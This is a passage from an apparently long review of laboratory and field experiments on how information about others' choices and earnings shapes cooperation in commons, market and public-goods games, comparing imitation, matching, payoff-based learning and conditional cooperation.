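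In three of the groups, players learned only the group's total and their own payoff after each round. These groups took about the Nash level of 128 units in total, and came particularly close to it in the last ten rounds. In the other three groups, players also saw what each member had taken and earned. These groups took more, and their average total was statistically indistinguishable from 136 units, halfway between the Nash level and the open-access level of 144. A group that takes 136 units earns 21% of the maximum possible payoff, compared with 39.5% at the Nash level. Players earned an average of $15.54 with individual information and $17.68 without it. These amounts include a fixed sum per round, so earnings from the commons itself fell by a larger proportion.

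Restraint was rare in both conditions. Players took 9 units or fewer in 10.6% of their choices when they could not see individual earnings and in 4.6% when they could. Use also became more equal across players, as one would expect if they were all moving towards the level of the same heavy user.

With only three groups per condition, there are 20 ways to split the six group averages into two sets of three, so a standard two-sided test could not give a p-value below 0.1 even if the two sets did not overlap. Over the whole experiment they did overlap, because one group without individual information took more than one group with it. In the last ten rounds, all three groups with the information took more than the other three. Villena and Zecchetto instead averaged the groups in each condition round by round and compared the two series of 20 averages. The difference was clearly significant over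 all 20 rounds. Over the last ten, it was significant at the 5% level in one test and narrowly missed the 10% level in a more cautious one. But repeated rounds from the same three groups give little information about how much three new groups might differ.

Their analysis of individual choices supports a mixture of rules. With or without individual information, the average that the others had taken best predicted how players changed their take, and the best reply also helped to predict it. When players could see individual earnings, they also moved towards the top earner's take, and more strongly than towards the best reply. They moved slightly away from the take that would have been best for the group. Takes also drifted upward in a way that none of the rules explained. Players who want to earn more than the others would also move towards the heaviest use, so this experiment cannot separate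 copying from rivalry either.

### Knowing the formula

In *Does information matter in the commons?*, Apesteguia (2006) varied only whether players knew the payoff formula. Twelve groups of six students in Bonn played a commons game for 50 rounds. Six groups knew the formula, and the other six knew only that their return from the commons depended on what everybody invested. After each round, all players saw the group's total and their own payoffs, but never what any other individual had invested or earned.

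An earlier version, *Does Information Matter?* (Apesteguia, 2001), gives the benchmarks. At the Nash level each person invests 20 units and earns 279 points, and at the efficient level each invests 15.58 and earns 531. Average investment was 19.31 in groups that knew the formula and 18.63 in groups that did not, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Players without the formula varied their choices more in the first third of the experiment, presumably because they were exploring, but later settled down.

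Apesteguia's 2001 paper reports that best response predicted individual choices poorly, but the published version concludes that it described them remarkably well, apart from an erratic start among players who did not know the formula. The averages alone cannot show which conclusion is right, because a group's average can be close to the Nash level while its members' choices are not.

These results fit well with Villena and Zecchetto's. In both experiments, people who could see only the group's total stayed near the Nash level, whether or not they knew the formula. Use rose clearly above that level only when people could see each other's earnings. Information about others may also matter when use depletes the resource. In the experiments reported in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (2013), participants with more information about the others ran the resource down faster in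 the first round.

### Fifty market experiments compared

Single experiments with a handful of groups leave plenty of room for chance. Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, therefore collected results from published experiments on markets and public goods. The market data cover 50 treatments from 18 studies, all with groups of more than two. Fiala and Suetens measured the outcome of each treatment by its degree of collusion,

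(average choice − Nash choice) / (efficient choice − Nash choice),

where "efficient" means best for the firms. This is 0 at the Nash level, 1 at the efficient level and negative when firms compete harder than at Nash. The students in Bonn who saw their rivals score −0.30 on this scale, and a commons group in which each of eight users takes 17 units scores −0.14.

Treatments in which players saw one another's earnings scored −0.53 on average, and the others scored 0. When Fiala and Suetens controlled for other kinds of feedback and features of the game, showing individual earnings lowered the score by between 0.40 and 0.78. Showing individual choices raised it by about 0.5 in most of these estimates. However, many experiments show choices and earnings together, so the two effects are hard to separate cleanly.

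Publication bias does not seem to explain the effect of showing earnings. Fiala and Suetens dropped every study that varied the feedback between its own treatments, since journals might have accepted those studies because the feedback made a difference. In the roughly two dozen remaining treatments, showing earnings still lowered collusion.

Fiala and Suetens also argue that the effect builds up during play, because earnings feedback made no significant difference to choices in the first round. This is weak evidence, because their first-round estimate was −0.48, about as large as many of the estimates for whole experiments, but so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero.

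None of these experiments let players talk. Fiala and Suetens cite an experiment by Gomez-Martinez, Onderstal and Sonnemans in which firms could communicate and information about earnings led to more collusion. People who share a real pasture can usually talk to one another, so the harm from visible earnings in these experiments may not carry over to them.

### What happens after the first fifty rounds

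In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck, Oprea and Weidenholzer asked whether people go on imitating once they have had enough time to see where it leads. They had 72 students play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, in pairs or in threes, with new partners after every 400 rounds. The students did not know the payoff formula, but a graph showed them everybody's last choice and payoff. Each player earned

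10 + (120/X − 10)x

points per round. The group's revenue is 120 however much it produces, and each unit costs 10, so players do best together by producing as little as the rules allow, which was 0.1 units each. In a pair, that earns each player 69 points. The Nash level of 3 units earns them 40 and the competitive level of 6 earns them 10. The temptation to break ranks is strong. Against a partner who produces 0.1, a player who moves to 1 unit earns about 109 and leaves the partner with about 20.

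In the first 50 rounds, choices rose as in earlier experiments, and the median in pairs was 4.54, well above the Nash level. The median then fell past the Nash level, to 0.28 in the last 400 rounds. In groups of three it fell from 3.46 to 2.08, compared with a Nash level of 2.67. Fifty rounds took these students a little over three minutes, while earlier experiments needed more than an hour for the same number. The change in behavior apparently depended on how many rounds people had played rather than how long they had to think.

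To find out how players escaped, Friedman and colleagues estimated how well three rules explained their changes from round to round. The first was to copy the top earner, and the second was to match the others' average choice, whatever it earned. The third, "win-continue, lose-reverse", uses only a player's own experience. The player keeps changing their choice in the same direction if the last change raised their profit, and reverses direction if it lowered it. In the first 50 rounds, players moved strongly towards the highest choice in view, and matching had no detectable influence. In the last 50 rounds it was the other way round. There were signs of win-continue, lose-reverse throughout.

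Matching alone would keep a group where it started, but combined with win-continue, lose-reverse, it can take the group to the efficient outcome. Suppose two players each produce 3 units and earn 40. If both cut back to 2, each earns 50, so both continue to cut. If one then returns to 3, that player earns 52 and the partner 38, but the partner matches the move in the next round and both are back at 40. The gain from raising production alone lasts one round, and after that both players are better off if they cut back together.

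The players did not learn to cooperate by calculating. At the end of some sessions, Friedman and colleagues paid students for correct answers about which of two choices would earn more. All 12 students from pairs knew that when both players produce little, either can earn more by producing more, but none knew that a player at the Nash level would lose by doubling production. Their cooperation also depended on expecting more rounds together, and it tended to collapse in the last few rounds with the same partner. With practice, it lasted longer. In pairs, the average spell of collusion rose from 24 rounds in the first 400 to 174 in the last 400.

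Friedman and colleagues' estimates did not include Bergin and Bernhardt's rule of copying the action with the best average payoff, so that rule remains a possible explanation.

### Two are few, four are many

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with six groups of two and six groups of four. They kept the 1,200 rounds of four seconds and the graph, but changed the payoff to x(99 − X), the formula of an ordinary commons. Each group stayed together for all 1,200 rounds, which should make cooperation easier.

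The table reports results from both experiments on Fiala and Suetens's scale, where 0 is the Nash level and 1 is the efficient level. The third column gives the competitive level for comparison.

| Experiment | Players | Competitive level | First 50 rounds | Last 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 2 | −1.03 | −0.42 | 0.57 |
| Friedman and colleagues | 3 | −0.52 | −0.16 | 0.26 |
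| Oechssler and colleagues | 2 | −2.00 | −0.51 | 0.45 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 4 | −0.67 | −1.25 | −0.33 |

Pairs again moved from overuse to restraint, so the result does not depend on the unusual payoff formula in the original experiment. But the averages combine three pairs that sustained the efficient level with three that settled near the Nash level.

Groups of four, by contrast, produced more than the competitive level on average in the first 50 rounds. The price could not fall below zero, which kept losses small in the worst rounds, and players still earned 112 points per round on average. Average output then fell until about round 600, but it never fell as low as the Nash level. In three of the six groups, output stayed close to the competitive level. Only one group came near the efficient level, around round 800, and it did not stay there. Over the last 400 rounds, players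 earned 222 points per round on average, compared with 392 at the Nash level and 613 at the efficient level.

Experience therefore seems to help less as groups grow. Matching is a clear signal between two players because each can see that the other has responded. In a group of four, a player who cuts back sees three others who may all be doing different things, and one heavy producer is enough to remove the reward for restraint. None of these studies tested a group of eight for 1,200 rounds, but the results for four give little reason to expect that eight users of a commons would learn to hold back just by seeing one another's earnings for long enough.

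### When people can see their own options

Knowing the payoff formula made no difference in Apesteguia's commons, where nobody could see what others earned. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, studied the effect of such knowledge over a longer time when people can also see a rival's earnings. They had 36 pairs play 600 eight-second rounds of a game much like Friedman and colleagues', with choices from 0.1 to 6 and a Nash level of 3. Everyone saw both players' choices and payoffs. In half of the pairs, each player also saw a curve of what every possible choice would have earned them in the last round, given their partner's choice. The curve makes best response easy, because a player only has to find its highest point.

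| Rounds | Average choice without the curve | Average choice with the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.65 | 3.37 |
| 26–300 | 2.22 | 2.93 |
| 301–600 | 1.23 | 2.62 |

The curve helped at first, because players who had it moved quickly to the Nash level while the others rose above it by copying. Later, players without the curve learned to cooperate, while those with it stayed close to the Nash level, with an average statistically indistinguishable from 3. Median earnings in the last 300 rounds were 9.56 euros without the curve and 6.01 euros with it. Huck and colleagues found a similar pattern in games of 1,200 and 2,400 shorter rounds, although pairs with the curve cooperated slightly more there.

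The changes in individual choices explain the reversal. During the first 25 rounds, players without the curve tended to raise their choice if their partner had chosen more but did not lower it if their partner had chosen less, as they would if they were copying the top earner. Later they followed their partner in both directions, which is matching, and they also used win-continue, lose-reverse. Players with the curve mostly moved towards the best reply in both periods.

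Huck and colleagues argue that people find it harder to give up a rule that works fairly well than one that works badly. Copying the top earner leads a pair towards the competitive level, where each player earns half a cent per round. Best response leads them to the Nash level, where each earns 2 cents. Players earning 2 cents are still well below the 3.45 cents they could earn by cooperating, but they have less reason to try something else than players earning half a cent.

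They call for models with two tiers, rather than a single new learning rule to replace imitation or best response. In the lower tier, a person follows a simple rule for a while, such as copying the top earner, matching or best response. In the upper tier, the person changes the rule based on experience. What people can see affects which rule they start with and how readily they drop it. Standard models leave out the upper tier and assume that people never change their rule.

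The model in *Evolving Rules* has an upper tier, because its firms drop rules that have earned them little. But the firms choose only between imitation and best response, so they cannot reach the efficient outcome by matching. A model that fits these experiments would have to include more rules and describe when people start looking for a new one. Huck and colleagues leave that open. They also point out that contact with other groups or a choice of partners, neither of which their players had, might change what people learn.

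## Experiments on public-goods games

In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West (2021) collected results from 237 laboratory public-goods games with 17,940 participants, who played for at least five rounds and could not talk to or punish one another. Participants contributed 49% of their money on average in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. In all these games, a contributed unit returned less than one unit to the contributor (m = r/n < 1), so a selfish player who understood the payoffs would have given nothing from the start. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) point out in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that contributions rarely disappear altogether, even after many rounds.

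### Four explanations of the decline

In a group of four where each person has 20 points per round and r = 1.6, every contributed point returns 0.4 to each member, so the member who gives least always earns most. If everyone copied the top earner, they would all drop to the lowest contribution in the group after one round. When four people start by picking amounts between 0 and 20 at random, the lowest is a little under 4 on average, so the average contribution would fall from half of the endowment to less than a fifth. Real groups take many rounds to fall that far, so copying the top earner can be only part of what people do.

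People may also learn by trial and error from their own earnings, like the market players who kept changing their choice in the same direction as long as their earnings rose. Someone who gives 10 points less gains 6 if the others do not change. But if the others cut their contributions by a total of 15 points in the same round, the player's earnings stay the same, so the player learns nothing from giving less.

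A third explanation is conditional cooperation, in which people are willing to give if others do. Suppose that three members match the average of what the others gave in the last round, while the fourth always gives nothing. If the three begin by giving 10 points each, they give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. Without the free-rider, they would have kept giving 10.

Under logit choice, contributions are mistakes. They can start high and fall because people make fewer errors with practice, or because contributions move only gradually towards the level that errors sustain.

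| Explanation | What people respond to | Contributions fall faster if |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the top earner | Groupmates' earnings | Groupmates' earnings are visible |
| Learning from one's own payoffs | Own earnings in earlier rounds | One's own choice has a large effect on one's earnings |
| Conditional cooperation | Groupmates' contributions | More members give little |
| Logit choice | The cost of each option | A contribution costs more (m is lower) |

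### Matching what others give

The main evidence for conditional cooperation comes from the strategy method, which Fischbacher and Gächter used. Participants state in advance how much they would give for each possible average contribution by their groupmates, so their answers do not depend on what they expect the others to do. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, report that usually 50% to 55% of participants give more when others give more, and 20% to 30% give nothing whatever the others do. Researchers using this method have concluded that only 4% to 10% of participants are confused about the game.

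Before their main experiment, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had each of their 616 participants in Lausanne play one round with three computers. Participants knew that the computers would choose at random and would gain nothing from a contribution. Even so, 82% contributed, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. The same people gave 47% in the first round with human groupmates, so most of that early giving does not seem to depend on other people benefiting from it.

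At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether someone who wants to maximise earnings in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. The correct answer is no, because a contributed point costs 0.6 whatever the others do. Of the participants, 25% answered no, 53% yes and 19% sometimes. The shares answering no and yes resemble the shares of free-riders and conditional cooperators under the strategy method. They therefore suggest that many conditional cooperators are selfish people who think they are playing something like a stag hunt, in which the best choice does depend on what others do.

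Misunderstanding of this kind cannot be the only explanation, though. Of the 153 people who gave the correct answer, 75 had contributed to the computers a few minutes earlier, in a second round with them after the main game. They may have acted out of habit or carelessness. When the researchers asked participants about their motives, 54% of those who responded said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, and 28% said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, which is the motive that conditional cooperation assumes.

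Matching may also fade with experience. According to Burton-Chellew and Guérin, Andreozzi and colleagues found that the apparent preference for conditional cooperation weakens as people play, whereas standard accounts assume that preferences stay the same and only expectations about others get worse. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, compared several behavioural rules and found that a rule for increasing one's own income best described individual choices. Conditional cooperation disappeared when they made the consequences of contributing clearer.

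### Showing earnings and contributions separately

Most experiments show participants both what their groupmates gave and what they themselves earned, and the two rise and fall together. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated these two kinds of feedback. They used Fischbacher and Gächter's game and instructions, with groups of four, 20 points each and r = 1.6, and varied only the feedback over nine rounds. No participant in the 154 groups saw their groupmates' earnings.

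| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only contributions. The most revealing comparison is between the second row and the last. Anyone who understands the game, including a conditional cooperator, can work out earnings from contributions, and so has no reason to react to being told the earnings as well. Yet this extra information made contributions fall 1.5 points per round faster.

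Seeing earnings also led to the largest fall in what people gave to the computers after the game, which suggests that these people had learned something about the payoffs. But regular reminders of money might have made them care more about it, which would also have reduced what they gave to the computers.

The experiment gives much weaker evidence that others' contributions do not matter. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups that saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval extends to 2.2 points, which is more than the estimated difference of 1.7 between seeing earnings and seeing contributions. With only 21 groups in the comparison, a sizeable effect of conditional cooperation could have gone undetected.

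### When one's own earnings are hard to read

Learning from one's own earnings is easier in some games than in others, and Burton-Chellew and West used this to test the explanation. In the group of four above, a player's own choice can change their earnings by at most 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, while the groupmates' choices can change them by up to 0.4 × 60 = 24. The player therefore controls 12 of the 36 points, or a third. In general this share, which Burton-Chellew and West call influence, is

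(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(n − 1)].

It falls when the group grows or when m rises. In both cases the groupmates' contributions hide the effect of one's own.

Across the 237 games, contributions fell faster where influence was higher. But concern for others could produce the same pattern, because people who like to help have more reason to keep giving when each contribution does more good. To rule this out, Burton-Chellew and West hid the other players. They told 216 participants in Oxford to put coins into a "black box" that returned coins according to a fixed formula plus chance. The apparent chance was the contributions of other participants. In groups of three with m = 0.4, where influence was 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15% in 16 rounds. Contributions ended at just over 50% both in groups of twelve with the same m, where influence was 12%, and in groups of three with m = 0.8, where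 influence was 11%. Altruism or fairness cannot explain these results, because the participants did not know that their contributions affected anyone else.

The same formula helps explain the uneven effect of group size, which Anderson and colleagues could only partly account for with altruism. The table shows the formula applied to the games they discussed and to a later experiment.

| Group size | m | Influence | Contributions |
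|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 44% | 6% |
| 40 | 0.3 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 10% | No effect of size |
| 40 | 0.75 | 1% | No effect of size |
| 100 | 0.1 | 8% | Indistinguishable from 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9% | Indistinguishable from 100 |

At m = 0.3 the larger group makes learning much harder. At m = 0.75 learning is already hard in a group of four, so a larger group adds little difficulty. The last two rows come from *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019), in which people made one decision per day for two weeks. The experiment kept r at 10 in both groups, which keeps influence almost constant, and contributions declined slowly and almost identically. The fit is encouraging, but the formula explains these results after the fact, which is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

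Difficult conditions slow this kind of learning but do not always prevent it. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, participants in longer games learned to give less even in groups of twelve or at m = 0.8, and they also learned when their groupmates were computers playing at random.

Learning from one's own earnings also makes a different prediction from copying when m is above 1, so that each person does best by giving everything. Imitators who watch their groupmates' earnings should stop giving, as in the earlier example with five players and r = 6, while people who learn from their own earnings should give more over time. In the ten games of this kind that Burton-Chellew and West analysed, 255 players began at 66% on average, whereas altruists would have given everything from the first round. Contributions rose more strongly where influence was higher,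 but the changes were small because influence was never above 11%.

Trial and error can also sustain some contributions. Nax and Perc (2015), in *Directional learning and the provisioning of public goods*, modelled players who know nothing about the game or the other players. Players become slightly more likely to contribute if starting to contribute raised their payoff or stopping lowered it. In the opposite cases they become slightly less likely. A player who starts alone at m = 0.4 loses 0.6 and learns to stop. But if three players start in the same round, each gets back 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 for the unit they gave, and all three learn to continue. At m = 0.6 two players are enough. This gives a reason for contributions to rise with m that does not depend on altruism or on how costly an error is. Nax and Perc prove that average contributions still stay below half in the long run whenever m is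 below 1, and approach zero if players rarely change at random and otherwise always follow their payoffs.

### People who look at success

*Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015) studies the effects of copying by sorting people by the information they wanted. In the first part, 200 participants in Groningen played several games in groups of five, for 20 rounds each. Before each choice they could pay 2 points to see up to four facts about their groupmates, each fact being one person's last decision or last payoff. In 86.7% of requests, people asked either for the decisions of all four groupmates or for both the decisions and the payoffs of two. Most people had a strong preference for one kind of information. Of the 145 who asked for information in every social game, 92 always preferred the same kind, with 69 looking at decisions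 and 23 at success.

A month later, 160 of the participants returned. The researchers put them into 16 groups of people who looked at what most others did, 8 groups of people who looked at success and 8 mixed groups. All groups played the same games. One was a social dilemma, the earlier public-goods game with n = 5 and r = 3, in which a contribution was worth 30 points and every payoff included random noise.

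Groups of people who looked at success cooperated significantly less than groups of people who looked at decisions (p = 0.013), and they also earned less. Mixed groups came in between. Based on the reported test statistics, group type accounts for about a quarter of the variation in cooperation among the 32 groups. The two types of people started out alike, with 36% of those who looked at decisions and 35% of those who looked at success cooperating in the first round.

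The noise helps explain why looking at success is so harmful. Van den Berg and colleagues gave the noise a standard deviation as large as the cost of contributing. A free-rider earns more than a contributor in the same group by that full cost on average, so a single comparison between the two favours the free-rider about 76% of the time. But a contributor who tries free-riding for a round gains only 40% of the cost, so even if nobody else changes, that round looks better only 61% of the time. People therefore learn to free-ride faster from their groupmates' payoffs than from their own.

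Individual choices fit this account. When people saw others' payoffs, they were more likely to switch if the opposite choice had earned more, and this effect was equally strong for contributors and free-riders. Small payoff gaps usually did not make them switch. When people saw only others' decisions, contributors were more likely to continue if more of their groupmates had contributed, while free-riders started to contribute in 35% of cases regardless of how many groupmates had. Researchers also found this pattern, called moody conditional cooperation, on networks.

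Participants paid for information in only 36% of rounds. In the other rounds, they cooperated 63% of the time if they had cooperated in the previous round and 16% of the time if they had not. These habits alone would hold cooperation at about 30%. Van den Berg and colleagues simulated groups that combined these habits with the measured reactions to each kind of information, and the simulated groups differed in the same direction as the real ones.

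One limitation is that the researchers grouped people by preference instead of randomly assigning a way of learning, so people who look at success may differ in other ways that only show up after the first round. Another is that the 8 success groups needed 40 people, but only 23 had looked at success consistently in every social game. The other 17 or more had a weaker or less well-established preference, which probably makes the measured difference smaller than it would be between pure types.

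The mix of learners also varies between places. Molleman and Gächter (2018), in *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making*, used the same dilemma with 320 people in China and 220 in Britain. The Chinese participants asked for information much more often and tended to copy whatever had earned their peers more, while the British tended to cooperate only if enough others did. Molleman and Gächter had expected people from the more collectivist society to follow the majority more closely.

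In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) varied the information that people received. Information about others never increased cooperation and usually lowered it, and people gave least when they could see how successful individuals behaved. In the final round, the median contribution was below 15% of the endowment in all eight social-learning treatments (24 people each) and zero in five of them.

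Burton-Chellew and colleagues also identified a problem with the evidence for conditional cooperation. Researchers often observe that people who gave less than their groupmates give more in the next round, and people who gave more give less, as if adjusting towards the group. But the same movement appeared among 288 people who received no information at all. Someone who picks any amount from 0 to 20 at random will give 10 points more on average after giving nothing, because they cannot go lower. Studies that infer matching from such changes need a comparison group that cannot see what others do.

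### How well errors fit

Logit choice accounts for some of the broad facts without any learning from others. Besides the patterns described earlier, it implies that people will give something to a computer. When payoffs are measured in units of the endowment, a β of about 9 makes the formula from Anderson and colleagues match the 18% that Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants gave in the last round after seeing their own earnings. A β of about 5 matches the 29% given in the last round by those who saw only contributions. Both groups faced the same payoffs, so the difference in β reflects how much people had been able to learn, which the logit formula does not explain.

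Group size poses a similar problem for the logit formula, which predicts the same contributions in small and large groups at a given m. In the 237 games, contributions fell more slowly in larger groups even after Burton-Chellew and West took m into account. One could let β depend on group size, but then the formula would only describe the effect of group size, and trial-and-error learning would explain it.

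The distribution of contributions is a harder test of logit choice. With m below 1, a logit chooser is most likely to contribute nothing, and the probability of each contribution falls as its size rises. An altruistic logit chooser may be most likely to give everything. No mixture of these people produces a peak in the middle, because each person's most likely contribution is at one end of the scale. Yet Pereda and colleagues found such a peak, near the group's average, when they told participants that average after each day. When they showed how many people had given each amount but not the average, contributions split between everything and nothing by the sixth round.

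Participants in both conditions could see their own earnings, so these differences suggest that people reacted to what others did, as conditional cooperation or copying of common behaviour would predict. Pereda and colleagues also mention two earlier experiments with groups of four in which people gave more when they could see how much the others gave. In their own experiment, between 14% and 19% of people made the same choice on at least 80% of days, and the choices of more than half were uncorrelated with the group's behaviour. However, each condition had only one or two groups of 100, and two groups that received the same information behaved differently, so part of the contrast may be due to chance.

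### Longer games and a field study

Disapproval can lose its effect on contributions if it doesn't reduce earnings. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024), participants played 40 rounds of a public-goods game. Contributions rose steadily in groups where people could pay to reduce others' earnings. In groups where they could only send messages of disapproval, contributions declined after the early rounds and ended no higher than in groups that could do neither, so a shorter experiment would have made disapproval look effective.

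Evidence from outside the laboratory does not fit any of the learning accounts neatly. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) followed borrowers in Sierra Leone who took out loans as a group over five years. If a group did not repay in full, every member lost access to future credit. Cooperation declined over the long term, but Sabin and colleagues attribute much of the decline to departures from rational behaviour that varied systematically over time, rather than to people learning what served them best. The borrowers faced a different problem from the laboratory players, since a loan that must be repaid in full resembles the dike that needs enough contributors. A borrower whose payment decides whether the group keeps its credit can gain by paying, so learning to be selfish would not always mean learning to default.
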